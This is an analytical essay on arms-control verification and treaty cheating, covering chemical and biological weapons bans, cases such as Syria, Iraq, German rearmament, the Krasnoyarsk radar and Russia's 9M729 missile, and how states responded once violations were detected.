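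### Smaller programmes in South Africa and Iraq

South Africa joined the biological convention in 1975 and started a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, in 1981. An army doctor, Wouter Basson, ran it through front companies. The biological side was small and mostly supplied poisons for killing individuals, including cigarettes laced with anthrax. American and British diplomats pressed the government about the programme as apartheid ended, and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission made much of it public in 1998. A few scientists could do this work in one laboratory, so inspections designed to find arsenals might well have missed it.

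Iraq is often listed as a violator of the biological weapons ban, but when it made its weapons it had signed the convention and not yet ratified it. By its own later account, it had produced about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax, and had put some of them into bombs and missile warheads. It ratified the convention in 1991 because the Security Council demanded it. Its false declarations to UNSCOM after the war are the clearer offence.

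The Iraqi case also weakens the claim that nobody can verify a biological ban. UNSCOM's inspectors found that Iraq had imported tonnes more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents, but it did not admit putting them into weapons until after Saddam's son-in-law defected. However, UNSCOM had far more power than the convention's members have discussed giving inspectors, because Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions.

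### Seventy thousand tonnes destroyed

Eight countries have declared stocks of chemical weapons under the chemical convention, totalling about 72,000 tonnes. Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the total. Both missed the final 2012 deadline for destroying them, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. The last declared stockpile had been destroyed by July 2023, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023).

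The biological convention has no comparable achievement, but the destruction of 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons was not all due to the chemical treaty. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American stock, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. Other governments also helped to pay for Russia's destruction plants. Inspection let each side see that the other was keeping its word, which probably made it easier to finish, but both had begun the process before the convention existed.

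India is better evidence that the treaty mattered. In 1992 India and Pakistan, its main rival, jointly declared that neither had chemical weapons. In 1997, as a member of the new convention, India declared about 1,000 tonnes of them, and it had destroyed them all by 2009. It most likely admitted the lie, which Pakistan had not exposed, because the convention required a declaration that inspectors would check. Without the convention, India might still have quietly got rid of the stock.

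### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and the United States threatened airstrikes. It declared weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026), and an international operation removed 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents. But President Bashar al-Assad's government kept and used sarin, chlorine and mustard gas during the civil war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*. In 2017, the government attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin.

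The inspectors suspected early on that the declaration was false. They compared documents, interviewed officials and took samples, and from 2014 they reported 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions. The OPCW had settled only seven of these by March 2026. Inspectors could show that the government's account was inconsistent, but they couldn't find the missing weapons while that government controlled the country.

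After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government began to help the inspectors. By June 2026 it had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* recounts that in May 2026 the inspectors found more than 70 hidden rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing it. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some of the bombs matched those from the 2017 attack on Khan Shaykhun, and that the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta.

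Destruction started soon afterwards. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, the first time since 2014 that they had confirmed the destruction of declared Syrian weapons. In early November they found what they believe is more production or weapons equipment. Later that month Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026).

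The hidden weapons found so far are probably a small share of the original arsenal. Even at a generous estimate of 200 kilograms of agent each, 70 munitions would hold 14 tonnes, about 1 percent of what Syria gave up in 2013 and 2014. But more than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme, and the OPCW had visited only 20 of them in the year to March 2026. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a completely accurate declaration is possible, partly because of Israeli airstrikes.

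Inspection can be difficult even when the government is friendly. Inspectors had told the new authorities to leave 75 undeclared gas cylinders in place at a military base near Aleppo. When a team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and officials said a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them a month earlier. Inspectors who arrive after a clean-up may be unable to tell whether it was careless or deliberate.

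The Syrian operation removed most of a large arsenal during a civil war. This probably left Assad with much less sarin to use, but he still kept enough for more attacks.

### Russia's nerve agents and the war in Ukraine

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed them under inspection, but it did not declare the novichok nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. Ford points out that in January 1993, the day after the convention opened for signature, an American report already mentioned published allegations about a new nerve agent. In 2003 and 2005, the United States found Russia's declarations incomplete.

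Two decades of routine inspections did not resolve doubts about Russia's compliance. In March 2018, attackers poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. He survived, but the poison later killed a woman who had no connection to him. In 2020, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny also survived a novichok poisoning. He died in prison in 2024, and in February 2026 five European governments announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs. Russia denies responsibility in all three cases.

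The OPCW has several times confirmed that battlefield samples from Ukraine contained CS, a tear gas. Police may use CS against rioters, but the convention bans it as a method of warfare. In May 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other, and the OPCW has not said who used the gas.

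These weapons are far less destructive than the arsenal Russia gave up. A few grams of nerve agent are enough for an assassination, and any army can buy tear gas. Inspectors who visit declared plants and arsenals have little chance of finding either.

### How the cheating came to light

| Hidden activity | Ban | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet programme | Biological | An accident and defectors |
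| South African programme | Biological | Foreign intelligence, then a change of government |
| Iraqi programme | Biological (signed, not yet ratified) | Special inspectors and a defector |
| Syrian stocks | Chemical | Attacks, inspectors' questions, then a change of government |
| Libyan mustard-gas shells | Chemical | A change of government in 2011 |
| Russian novichoks | Chemical | A Soviet chemist's disclosures, then attempted murders |

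Routine inspection of declared sites did not by itself expose any of the cases in the table, which suggests that a ban needs people who can investigate suspicions at undeclared sites. UNSCOM could do this in Iraq, and the OPCW's special team for Syria could do it to a lesser extent. Routine inspection may still have deterred other governments from cheating, but those cases would not appear in the table.

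Counting known violations would make the two bans look about equally bad, but inspectors also raise the count by finding violations. The OPCW listed what was missing from Syria's chemical weapons declaration, and no organization does the same job under the biological ban.

### What else differs between the two bans?

Chemical weapons are more useful to most armies than biological ones. They act within minutes or hours, and Iraq showed in the 1980s that they could help against poorly protected troops. Assad could use sarin and chlorine to drive people out of rebel towns, whereas an epidemic might have spread to his own side. Governments therefore have more reason to cheat on the chemical ban. If both bans were violated equally often, that would be evidence that inspection helped.

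On the other hand, militarily useful amounts of chemical weapons are harder to hide than biological ones. Even without inspectors, other governments could watch for tonnes of precursors and large storage sites. Some of the chemical ban's success may come from this difference rather than from the OPCW, and the same inspectors would probably achieve less against biological weapons.

The chemical ban also had better timing. The Soviet Union signed the biological convention in the middle of the Cold War, while the chemical one arrived just after it, when Russia was short of money and wanted good relations with the West. The end of the Cold War also led Yeltsin to order a stop to the biological programme, even though that ban had no inspectorate. Russia in the 1990s is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because one government was subject to both bans. Outsiders watched it destroy its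 declared chemical arsenal, but they still argue about its biological one. Inspection clearly improved what they knew about Russia, but it is harder to tell how much it changed Russia's behaviour.

The two bans also differ in membership, which affects the comparison. North Korea joined the biological ban in 1987 but has never joined the chemical one, and the State Department accuses it of having both kinds of weapon. The prospect of inspection may have kept it out of the chemical ban. If so, inspection screened out a likely violator. Syria, by contrast, joined the chemical ban under threat of airstrikes while its government still wanted the weapons.

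The evidence for deterrence is therefore strongest for large arsenals. No member is known to have built a new chemical stockpile of thousands of tonnes after joining, and the risk of exposure is plausibly part of the reason. The ban has been much less effective at deterring violations that involve small quantities, such as a few bombs or a flask of nerve agent.

### Who acts on what inspectors find?

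The chemical convention provides more ways to respond to a violation than the biological one, but its own penalties are mild. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, four years after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. They restored its rights by consensus in July 2026, according to Eyon's *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026). Individual governments responded more forcefully. The United States bombed Syria after chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018, and Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories in July 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

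Inspectors can make such responses easier to justify by establishing who was responsible. In 2018 members voted to let the OPCW identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. In its fifth report, in January 2026, the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people. This was more than nine years after the attack and a year after the Assad government had fallen.

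Members have not extended that power to other countries. The OPCW can analyse samples from Ukraine but has no mandate to identify who used the gas there, and it can't open an investigation in Sudan on its own initiative. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in June 2026 that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself. China complained at the same meeting that some of the OPCW's accountability mechanisms had exceeded their mandates, according to Xinhua's *China calls for early resolution of Syrian chemical weapons issue* (2026).

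## Did cheating bring a military advantage?

The Soviet biological programme was enormous but probably did little to change the military balance. Germany's much smaller secret work in the 1920s probably changed it more. We therefore learn little about how dangerous violations were by counting them.

### When does a violation matter?

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf 2011) explains that American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset it. A violation was militarily significant if it was large enough to change the likely result of a war or crisis. The Reagan administration's standard of "effective verification" also covered lesser violations, because the administration believed that the Soviet Union would break rules even when it gained nothing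 militarily, and that tolerating this would be politically damaging.

In practice, officials repeatedly judged verification by military significance. During the Senate's hearings on the INF Treaty, the former negotiator Paul Nitze said verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side the benefit of it. Hafemeister (2005) adds in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that Secretary of State James Baker repeated this definition in 1992, but also wanted monitoring to reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate risk.

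Nitze's definition can be written as a condition about time:

*time to detect* + *time to respond* < *time until the violation matters*

Suppose a state starts building a forbidden missile force that would take five years to become dangerous, and its rival would need three years to offset it. The rival then has to detect the force within two years. If the cheating state finds a way to build the force in three years, the rival has to detect it on the first day.

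The military importance of a violation also depends on what other weapons the two sides have. In 1990 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had supplied East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria with 72 undeclared SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty banned. The US government called this a probable violation. But the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, more than 25 times as many. Hafemeister, a physicist who worked on these treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, also lists six smaller INF violations that he considers militarily insignificant. In one, Soviet crews parked missiles just outside the boundary of the destruction site.

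Politics also affects the judgement. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that the United States no longer sized its forces in response to Russia's. On that view, the United States would have had no reason to build more weapons even if Russia had kept more warheads than their new treaty allowed. Twenty years earlier, extra Soviet warheads would have caused alarm. According to the preface to Krass's book on verification, officials in the same government argue about how much evasion would be significant, and these arguments often conceal a disagreement about whether arms control is desirable.

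A state that cheats can gain in several ways:

- Immediate force, meaning weapons it can use now.
- A head start, meaning trained people, tested designs and factories that let it arm faster later.
- Bargaining power, meaning concessions from rivals who know or suspect what it has.
- Surprise, meaning that its enemy has prepared for the wrong threat.

A weapon can rarely give a state both surprise and bargaining power, because a rival will not make concessions over one it does not know about.

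### German rearmament

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, heavy artillery, submarines and military aircraft. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes two phases of German cheating. The first was mostly secret and lasted through the 1920s. The second began when Hitler took power in 1933 and was much faster.

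In the first phase, the German army kept its banned general staff under another name. From 1925, the arms firm Krupp's designers worked under a false company name to develop new artillery and a family of tanks that they called tractors. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret air base at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and the German and Soviet armies ran a tank school at Kazan. German engineers designed submarines for foreign navies, and German crews tested some of them at sea.

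Inspectors had a right to go anywhere at any time, but German liaison officers almost always gave the sites advance warning. Even so, the Allied control commission reported in December 1924 that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, was training extra volunteers and had kept too much equipment. Most of these issues were still unresolved when the Allies disbanded the commission in early 1927.

Koch and colleagues judge that no single violation in the 1920s had a dramatic military effect, but that together they prepared the way for the rearmament of the 1930s. Cheating therefore mostly gave Germany a head start. Versailles allowed it ten divisions. Hitler announced a plan for 36 when he renounced the limits in March 1935, and Germany mobilised more than 100 in 1939, so it raised most of its wartime army openly.

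The secret work probably saved the most time in aviation, tanks and submarines, where crews and designers need years of practice. Germany could have recruited and equipped ordinary infantry fairly quickly without it. Koch and colleagues, citing the historian Ian Johnson, report that the work at Kazan was critical to later German tank warfare.

Germany's head start also came from what the treaty allowed and required. The treaty did not forbid German firms from making weapons abroad, so Krupp could legally build guns in Sweden. It required soldiers to serve for at least 12 years, which gave Germany a small but highly professional army that could train a larger one. Destroying the old tanks and heavy guns also had an advantage. The army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, reportedly expected Germany to rearm with modern weapons while Britain and France still had large stocks of ageing ones.

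After 1935 Germany also gained bargaining power, largely because other countries believed it had forces that it did not yet have. The historian Barton Whaley, quoted by Koch and colleagues, writes that Germany went from hiding its preparations to hiding its weakness. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France greatly overestimated their strength. Koch and colleagues report that historians agree French or British military action would have succeeded quickly.

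### Japan's heavy cruisers

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons, and the London treaty of 1930 added limits on each navy's total cruiser tonnage. Several of Japan's heavy cruisers exceeded the individual limit, the *Atago* by about 20 percent. The extra weight allowed better armour and more weapons. Part of the excess was probably accidental, because Japanese designers underestimated weights.

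Excess tonnage was easy to hide because a foreign naval attaché could count a ship's guns from the quay but could not weigh the ship. British designers doubted that Japan could have built the cruiser *Mogami* at its announced 8,500 tons, but foreign navies had no reliable figures until after the Second World War.

The gain in immediate force was small. The London treaty allowed Japan 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers and the United States 180,000. If every Japanese heavy cruiser had been 20 percent overweight, Japan would have gained about 22,000 tons, the equivalent of roughly two extra ships. The American allowance would still have exceeded Japan's total by about 50,000 tons.

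Some of the extra weapons were a liability. The *Mogami* carried so many guns on such a light hull that it needed rebuilding soon after completion. In 1934 a storm capsized the *Tomozuru*, a torpedo boat that the navy had packed with weapons while trying to keep it small enough to escape the treaty limits. The navy then had to add ballast to many other ships or take weapons off them.

Japanese heavy cruisers fought well early in the Pacific War. At Savo Island in August 1942, a Japanese force sank four Allied heavy cruisers in one night. Training for night battles and excellent long-range torpedoes, which the treaties did not limit, explain this success better than extra tonnage does.

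The *Mogami* and its three sister ships also show how a state can prepare for the end of a treaty. Japan had used up its allowance of cruisers with eight-inch guns, so it armed these ships with smaller guns in turrets that it could replace. It fitted the eight-inch guns in 1939 and 1940, after leaving the naval treaties.

Japan prepared its giant battleships in a similar way. It began designing the *Yamato* in 1934, when the treaties still capped battleships at 35,000 tons, but started building it only after leaving them. The finished ship displaced about 64,000 tons. Japan hid the shipyard behind screens, and American intelligence underestimated the size of the ship's guns for most of the war. But the secrecy brought little benefit, because the guns of the *Yamato* and its sister ship had little effect on the war, and American aircraft sank both ships.

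### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be at the edge of each country because a large radar inland might also help guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defence. A country could perhaps build interceptors in secret and deploy them quickly, but a large radar took five to seven years to build and was too big to hide from satellites. A forbidden radar would therefore be an early sign that a country was preparing a wider defence.

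The Soviet government approved the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1979, and American analysts estimated that construction began in 1981 or 1982. The United States discovered it in July 1983. American planners had expected to find such a large radar sooner, since one of its buildings was designed to be about 270 feet tall, but it was still several years from being able to operate.

Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but some knew this was false. In an internal note of December 1986, later published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev admitted that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna pointed across Soviet territory.

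American experts disagreed about what the radar was for. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), an internal CIA report of June 1986 concluded that it would close a gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and that the Soviet Union had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. Former Soviet officials gave a similar account, saying that a lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building on permafrost.

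The Defense Department gave more weight to the danger of a nationwide defence. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, called such radars the foundation of any territorial defence. Robert Gates of the CIA told Congress that intelligence analysts were divided on how well the radar would serve such a defence. He also questioned the value of a defence that depended on a few large radars an enemy could attack. A study described in a press report, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, ruled out early warning as the radar's purpose. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* listed missile-tracking radar among the Soviet violations it considered militarily significant.

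The later evidence favours the CIA's explanation. In a history of the Soviet early-warning system, Podvig writes that the radar was part of a 1979 plan to modernise the network, which had a gap in its coverage to the northeast. He explains that the gap was not very dangerous because the only American missiles able to exploit it were on submarines in the Pacific and were not suited to destroying Soviet forces in a first strike.

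The radar brought no military gain because it was still unfinished in 1989, when the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. Hafemeister calls it a clear violation that was not militarily significant. American officials could not have been sure of that in 1983. But even with the radar, a nationwide defence would have needed many more interceptors than the 100 the treaty allowed, and no hidden stock of them has been found.

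### Russia's 9M729 missile

Unlike the radar, the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, went into service. In the American account, as Ford gives it, Russia began developing the missile in secret, probably by the mid-2000s, and was flight-testing it by 2008. Inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001. American officials said Russia disguised the missile's range by testing it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some other missiles, and over short distances from a mobile launcher.

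The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia denied any violation, finished developing the missile and deployed several battalions of it.

The missile seems able to fly well beyond the treaty's limit of 500 kilometres. The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025) cites analysts' estimates of up to about 2,500 kilometres. In Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025), a senior Ukrainian official said Russia had fired it at Ukraine twice in 2022 and 23 times between August and October 2025. The Jerusalem Post later reported that Russia had used it dozens of times, and that Ukrainian prosecutors said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

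The 9M729 missile's effect on the military balance is harder to judge. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in March 2017 that the missile put most NATO facilities in Europe at risk. In July he said that Russia gained no advantage in Europe from it, given where it was deployed. Both statements can be true, because Russia could already hit the same targets with cruise missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the INF Treaty did not limit. The 9M729 was still useful because mobile land launchers are cheaper than ships and easier to hide.

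The war in Ukraine also suggests that cheating brought little military advantage. Russia fired two dozen 9M729s in the autumn of 2025, but they added little to a bombardment that included hundreds of other missiles and thousands of drones. Russia did gain a head start of several years in ground-launched missiles of this range. But the United States already had a sea-launched missile it could adapt, and it tested a version from land 16 days after the treaty ended in August 2019.

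### Two large gains in eight cases

The table adds four cases from the nuclear, biological and chemical treaties. The dates are approximate, because outsiders often suspected a violation long before they could prove it.

| Case | Years hidden | Capability gained | Effect on the balance | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | 1919 to 1935 | Trained specialists, weapon designs, a larger army | Large, after open rearmament | Hitler ended the secrecy, and defeat in 1945 ended the advantage |
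| Japanese cruisers | Late 1920s to 1945 | Slightly stronger ships | Small | Japan left the treaties at the end of 1936 |
| Soviet biological programme | Early 1970s to 1992 | Capacity to make tonnes of anthrax | Probably small | Soviet collapse and Yeltsin's order |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 1981 to 1983 | An unfinished radar | None | Agreement to dismantle it in 1989 |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | 1980s to 1991 | Equipment and knowledge, but no bomb | None in the 1991 war | War and inspectors |
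| North Korean nuclear programme | 1980s to 1992, with enrichment hidden until 2002 | Nuclear weapons | Large and continuing | Nothing has ended it |
| Syrian chemical stocks | 2013 to 2024 | Sarin for further attacks | Local, in the civil war | Assad's fall |
| Russian 9M729 | Mid-2000s to 2014 | Ground-launched cruise missiles | Probably small | The treaty ended in 2019 and Russia kept the missile |

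Only Germany and North Korea gained a large military advantage that they still had after their rivals had found out and had time to respond. Germany's advantage helped it conquer much of Europe, and North Korea still has its nuclear weapons. Russia has also kept its missile, but the missile adds little to what Russia could already do.

Germany and North Korea had no substitute for what their treaties denied them. Germany could not threaten France with an army of 100,000 men, and no other weapon would have given North Korea what nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union, by contrast, already had thousands of nuclear warheads when it made anthrax and started building the Krasnoyarsk radar.

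They also used the secret period mainly to prepare, and built most of their forces after openly rejecting the limits. North Korea, for example, tested its first bomb only after leaving the NPT. Their rivals had warning in both cases, so the advantage depended on how they responded as well as on how well the cheating was hidden. Iraq also lacked a substitute for nuclear weapons and had made secret progress, but it lost a war before it could finish a bomb.

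### What the record may be missing

The eight cases are not a suitable sample for concluding that cheating brings a military advantage a quarter of the time. Koch and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study, which examines only cases where a state violated an agreement.

Successful cheating may also be missing from the record. Six of the eight cases involve governments that later fell or lost a major war, which often opened their archives or freed officials to talk. Governments that cheated successfully and stayed in power would be harder to study. A large hidden force would probably come to light in a long war, but a stock of nuclear material or a few warheads might never be discovered. To take a modest example, the United States learned of the 72 SS-23s only because East Germany announced that it was destroying its own.

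Judging violations one at a time can also hide a large gain. A Krupp "tractor" or a course for pilots would have looked trivial in 1928. Baker's addition to Nitze's definition, a test of whether small violations form a pattern, deals with this problem. But the same reasoning can make almost any violation look ominous. The Reagan administration combined the Krasnoyarsk radar with several lesser issues and warned that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide defence, which never appeared.

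Finally, a weapon can bring an advantage without anyone using it. North Korea has never fired a nuclear weapon in war, but any government considering an invasion must now take into account that it could. This effect is hard to measure because North Korea's enemies already had reason to avoid a war, since it could shell Seoul. Suspicion that a country has forbidden weapons can also provoke an attack. The mistaken belief that Iraq still had them helped bring about the invasion of 2003.

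## What happened after cheating was detected?

The Allies knew by 1924 that Germany was evading the Treaty of Versailles, and inspectors found evidence in the early 1990s that North Korea was cheating. Both countries still built the weapons their treaties prohibited. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned of this problem in his January 1961 article "After Detection—What?" Governments were then debating how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were neglecting how they would respond if they found one.

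### Why catching a cheat may not deter it

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) argues that the risk of detection deters a state only if it fears consequences that outweigh what it gains by cheating. The paper considers four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and military measures that go further.

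According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé expected little of world opinion because it has a short memory. He also thought that restoring the earlier military balance was a weak deterrent, and described the cheater's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A state that cheats gains if nobody notices, and if it is caught, it ends up no worse off than if it had never signed.

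To see why, suppose that a state gains 10 from a violation, that its rival detects the violation with probability *p*, and that the rival's response then reduces the state's payoff by *c*. The state's expected payoff is 10 − *pc* if it cheats and 0 if it complies.

| Rival's response | Value of cheating if detection is 30% likely | Value of cheating if detection is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Protests and mild sanctions (*c* = 2) | 9.4 | 8.2 |
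| Restoring the balance (*c* = 10) | 7 | 1 |
| Punishment (*c* = 30) | 1 | −17 |

In the first two rows, the state does better by cheating whether the chance of detection is low or high, so tripling that chance doesn't change its decision. Better monitoring deters the state only if the response to cheating is harsh.

The state also has to expect that response. If it thinks its rival will punish harshly only 30 percent of the time, its expected loss is 0.3 × 30 = 9 even if detection is certain, which is less than the gain.

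Iklé thought countries injured by a violation might well not punish it. To do so, they have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, and other policies may seem more important than responding to something that has already happened. Democracies also need evidence that their public will accept as authoritative and impartial. A democratic government that dreads the consequences of responding therefore has a reason to doubt the evidence. But democracies can also be too ready to believe evidence of cheating, as the United States and Britain were when they invaded Iraq in 2003.

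### Twelve questions about four cases

Koch and colleagues compared responses to violations by asking the same twelve questions about Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. The questions included what the violator hoped to gain, whether it had accepted the agreement willingly, how the other parties responded, and who cared more about the outcome.

| Case | Main responses | Result |
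|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919 to 1935 | Threats of occupation in the early 1920s, then mostly protests | Open rearmament |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989 | Refusal to conclude new treaties until the radar was gone | The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it |
| Iraq, 1991 to 2003 | Sanctions, inspections, airstrikes and finally invasion | Most banned weapons destroyed soon after 1991, but doubts lasted until the invasion |
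| North Korea, 1992 to 2009 | Negotiated deals, concessions and sanctions | Nuclear weapons |

Only the radar dispute ended peacefully with the violation undone, and that took more than six years. Koch and colleagues think unequal stakes may matter most. Germany wanted to restore its greatness. Britain had come to see the treaty as too harsh, and by 1927 both Britain and France were tired of enforcing it. Responsibility for investigating violations then passed to the League of Nations, which did nothing. Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il believed their regimes were at stake. In the radar dispute, the two sides were about equally determined at first, but the United States held out longer.

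Koch and colleagues suggest that threatening military action may be the best way to move a government that resists compliance. The Allies' 1922 threat to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, reportedly persuaded Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men. But when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, Germany shut out their inspectors for most of the year. Koch and colleagues also judge that the American and British airstrikes on Iraq in 1998 were counterproductive.

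They credit the 2003 invasion with resolving the Iraqi case, though it took an enormous toll. The invasion ended the uncertainty about Iraq's weapons, but most of them had been gone for years, so it is poor evidence that force makes a government disarm.

The study comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, which takes a hawkish view of arms control. Keith Payne, the institute's co-founder and a senior reviewer of the study, argues in the foreword to Dodge's 2026 paper that Washington usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. That outlook doesn't make the histories wrong, but the choice of cases favours a gloomy conclusion, because Koch and colleagues picked disputes that went on for years and left out any that diplomats settled quickly. Ford mentions some of the quicker settlements. By 1988 the Soviet Union had corrected several problems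 under the INF Treaty after American diplomats raised them, though it never admitted breaking the rules.

Two of the four agreements were also imposed on defeated countries, Germany and Iraq. Koch and colleagues think that governments are more likely to violate agreements they were forced to accept, so these two cases are poor guides to treaties that rivals negotiate freely. Their finding that two-party agreements are easier to enforce is based only on the radar case. It is still plausible, because American allies doubted that the radar was a serious violation and might have settled for less. Roberts adds that countries seldom want to punish cheating that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's.

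### Do sanctions work before anyone imposes them?

Sanctions have a poor record against nuclear weapons programmes that are already under way. Nicholas Miller found that they had stopped only three of 22 such programmes, according to a discussion of his book in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that this low success rate is a selection effect. Governments that would suffer badly from sanctions avoid starting a programme, so the United States mostly imposes them on governments that expected sanctions and went ahead anyway.

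For example, suppose that 20 governments want nuclear weapons and that 15 of them depend on American trade and protection. The threat of sanctions stops 14 of the 15 from starting a weapons program. The United States imposes sanctions on the other six, and one gives up. The imposed sanctions have a success rate of 17 percent, but the threat and the sanctions together have stopped 15 of the 20 governments.

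Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested whether the threat of American sanctions deters countries from seeking nuclear weapons. He used data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He compared the years before and after the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by passing laws that required penalties. After that, countries that depended more on the United States for their economy and security were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Miller reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

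On this theory, sanctions can still stop an existing programme if the government underestimated the risk. South Korea and Taiwan started theirs before the new laws and did not expect the penalties. Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down after broad international sanctions did more damage than they had expected.

The reviewers mostly find this convincing, but Julia Macdonald points out that supplier countries began restricting nuclear exports at about the same time in the 1970s, which makes the effect of American threats hard to isolate. Matthew Fuhrmann wonders whether the NPT explains part of the change, although Miller's results were similar when he accounted for membership.

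Andrew Coe disputes Miller's view that rewards work less well than sanctions. He argues that rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whether or not they stopped. The same applies to penalties. The punishment of 30 in the earlier example would deter the state only if it could avoid the punishment by complying.

Miller makes this point in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the American think tank CNAS. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal assurances about its security, and eight years later NATO helped overthrow its leader. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal.

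The United States has also let violators off when it needed them. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Washington wanted Pakistan's help and pressed it less about its nuclear programme. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, but its case shows how other priorities can weaken a threat of punishment, as Iklé feared.

The effects of threats and rewards are hard to separate in North Korea's case. Koch and colleagues think that it compromised only under military threat, and that the concessions it received later encouraged more provocations. Miller's commentary emphasises that the Agreed Framework of 1994 froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years, and that the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *From Crisis to Opportunity*, similarly find that policy towards North Korea had limited success when it included incentives.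 Roberts notes that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States, credited sanctions with helping to produce the decisions Washington wanted from North Korea. The 1994 freeze therefore followed both pressure and an offer, so we can't tell from it whether either would have worked alone.

### What public accusation achieved

The United States has published reports on other countries' compliance since 1984, at first only on the Soviet Union. Ford's history of these reports treats the Krasnoyarsk radar as their clearest success. The 1990 report said that an "uncompromising demand" for compliance was producing results, and the 1991 report said that the Soviet Union had started dismantling the radar.

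But besides accusing the Soviet Union, the United States had made further arms treaties conditional on removing the radar. Gorbachev was also improving relations with the West, and Ford himself observes that Soviet and Russian compliance has tended to improve and worsen with those relations.

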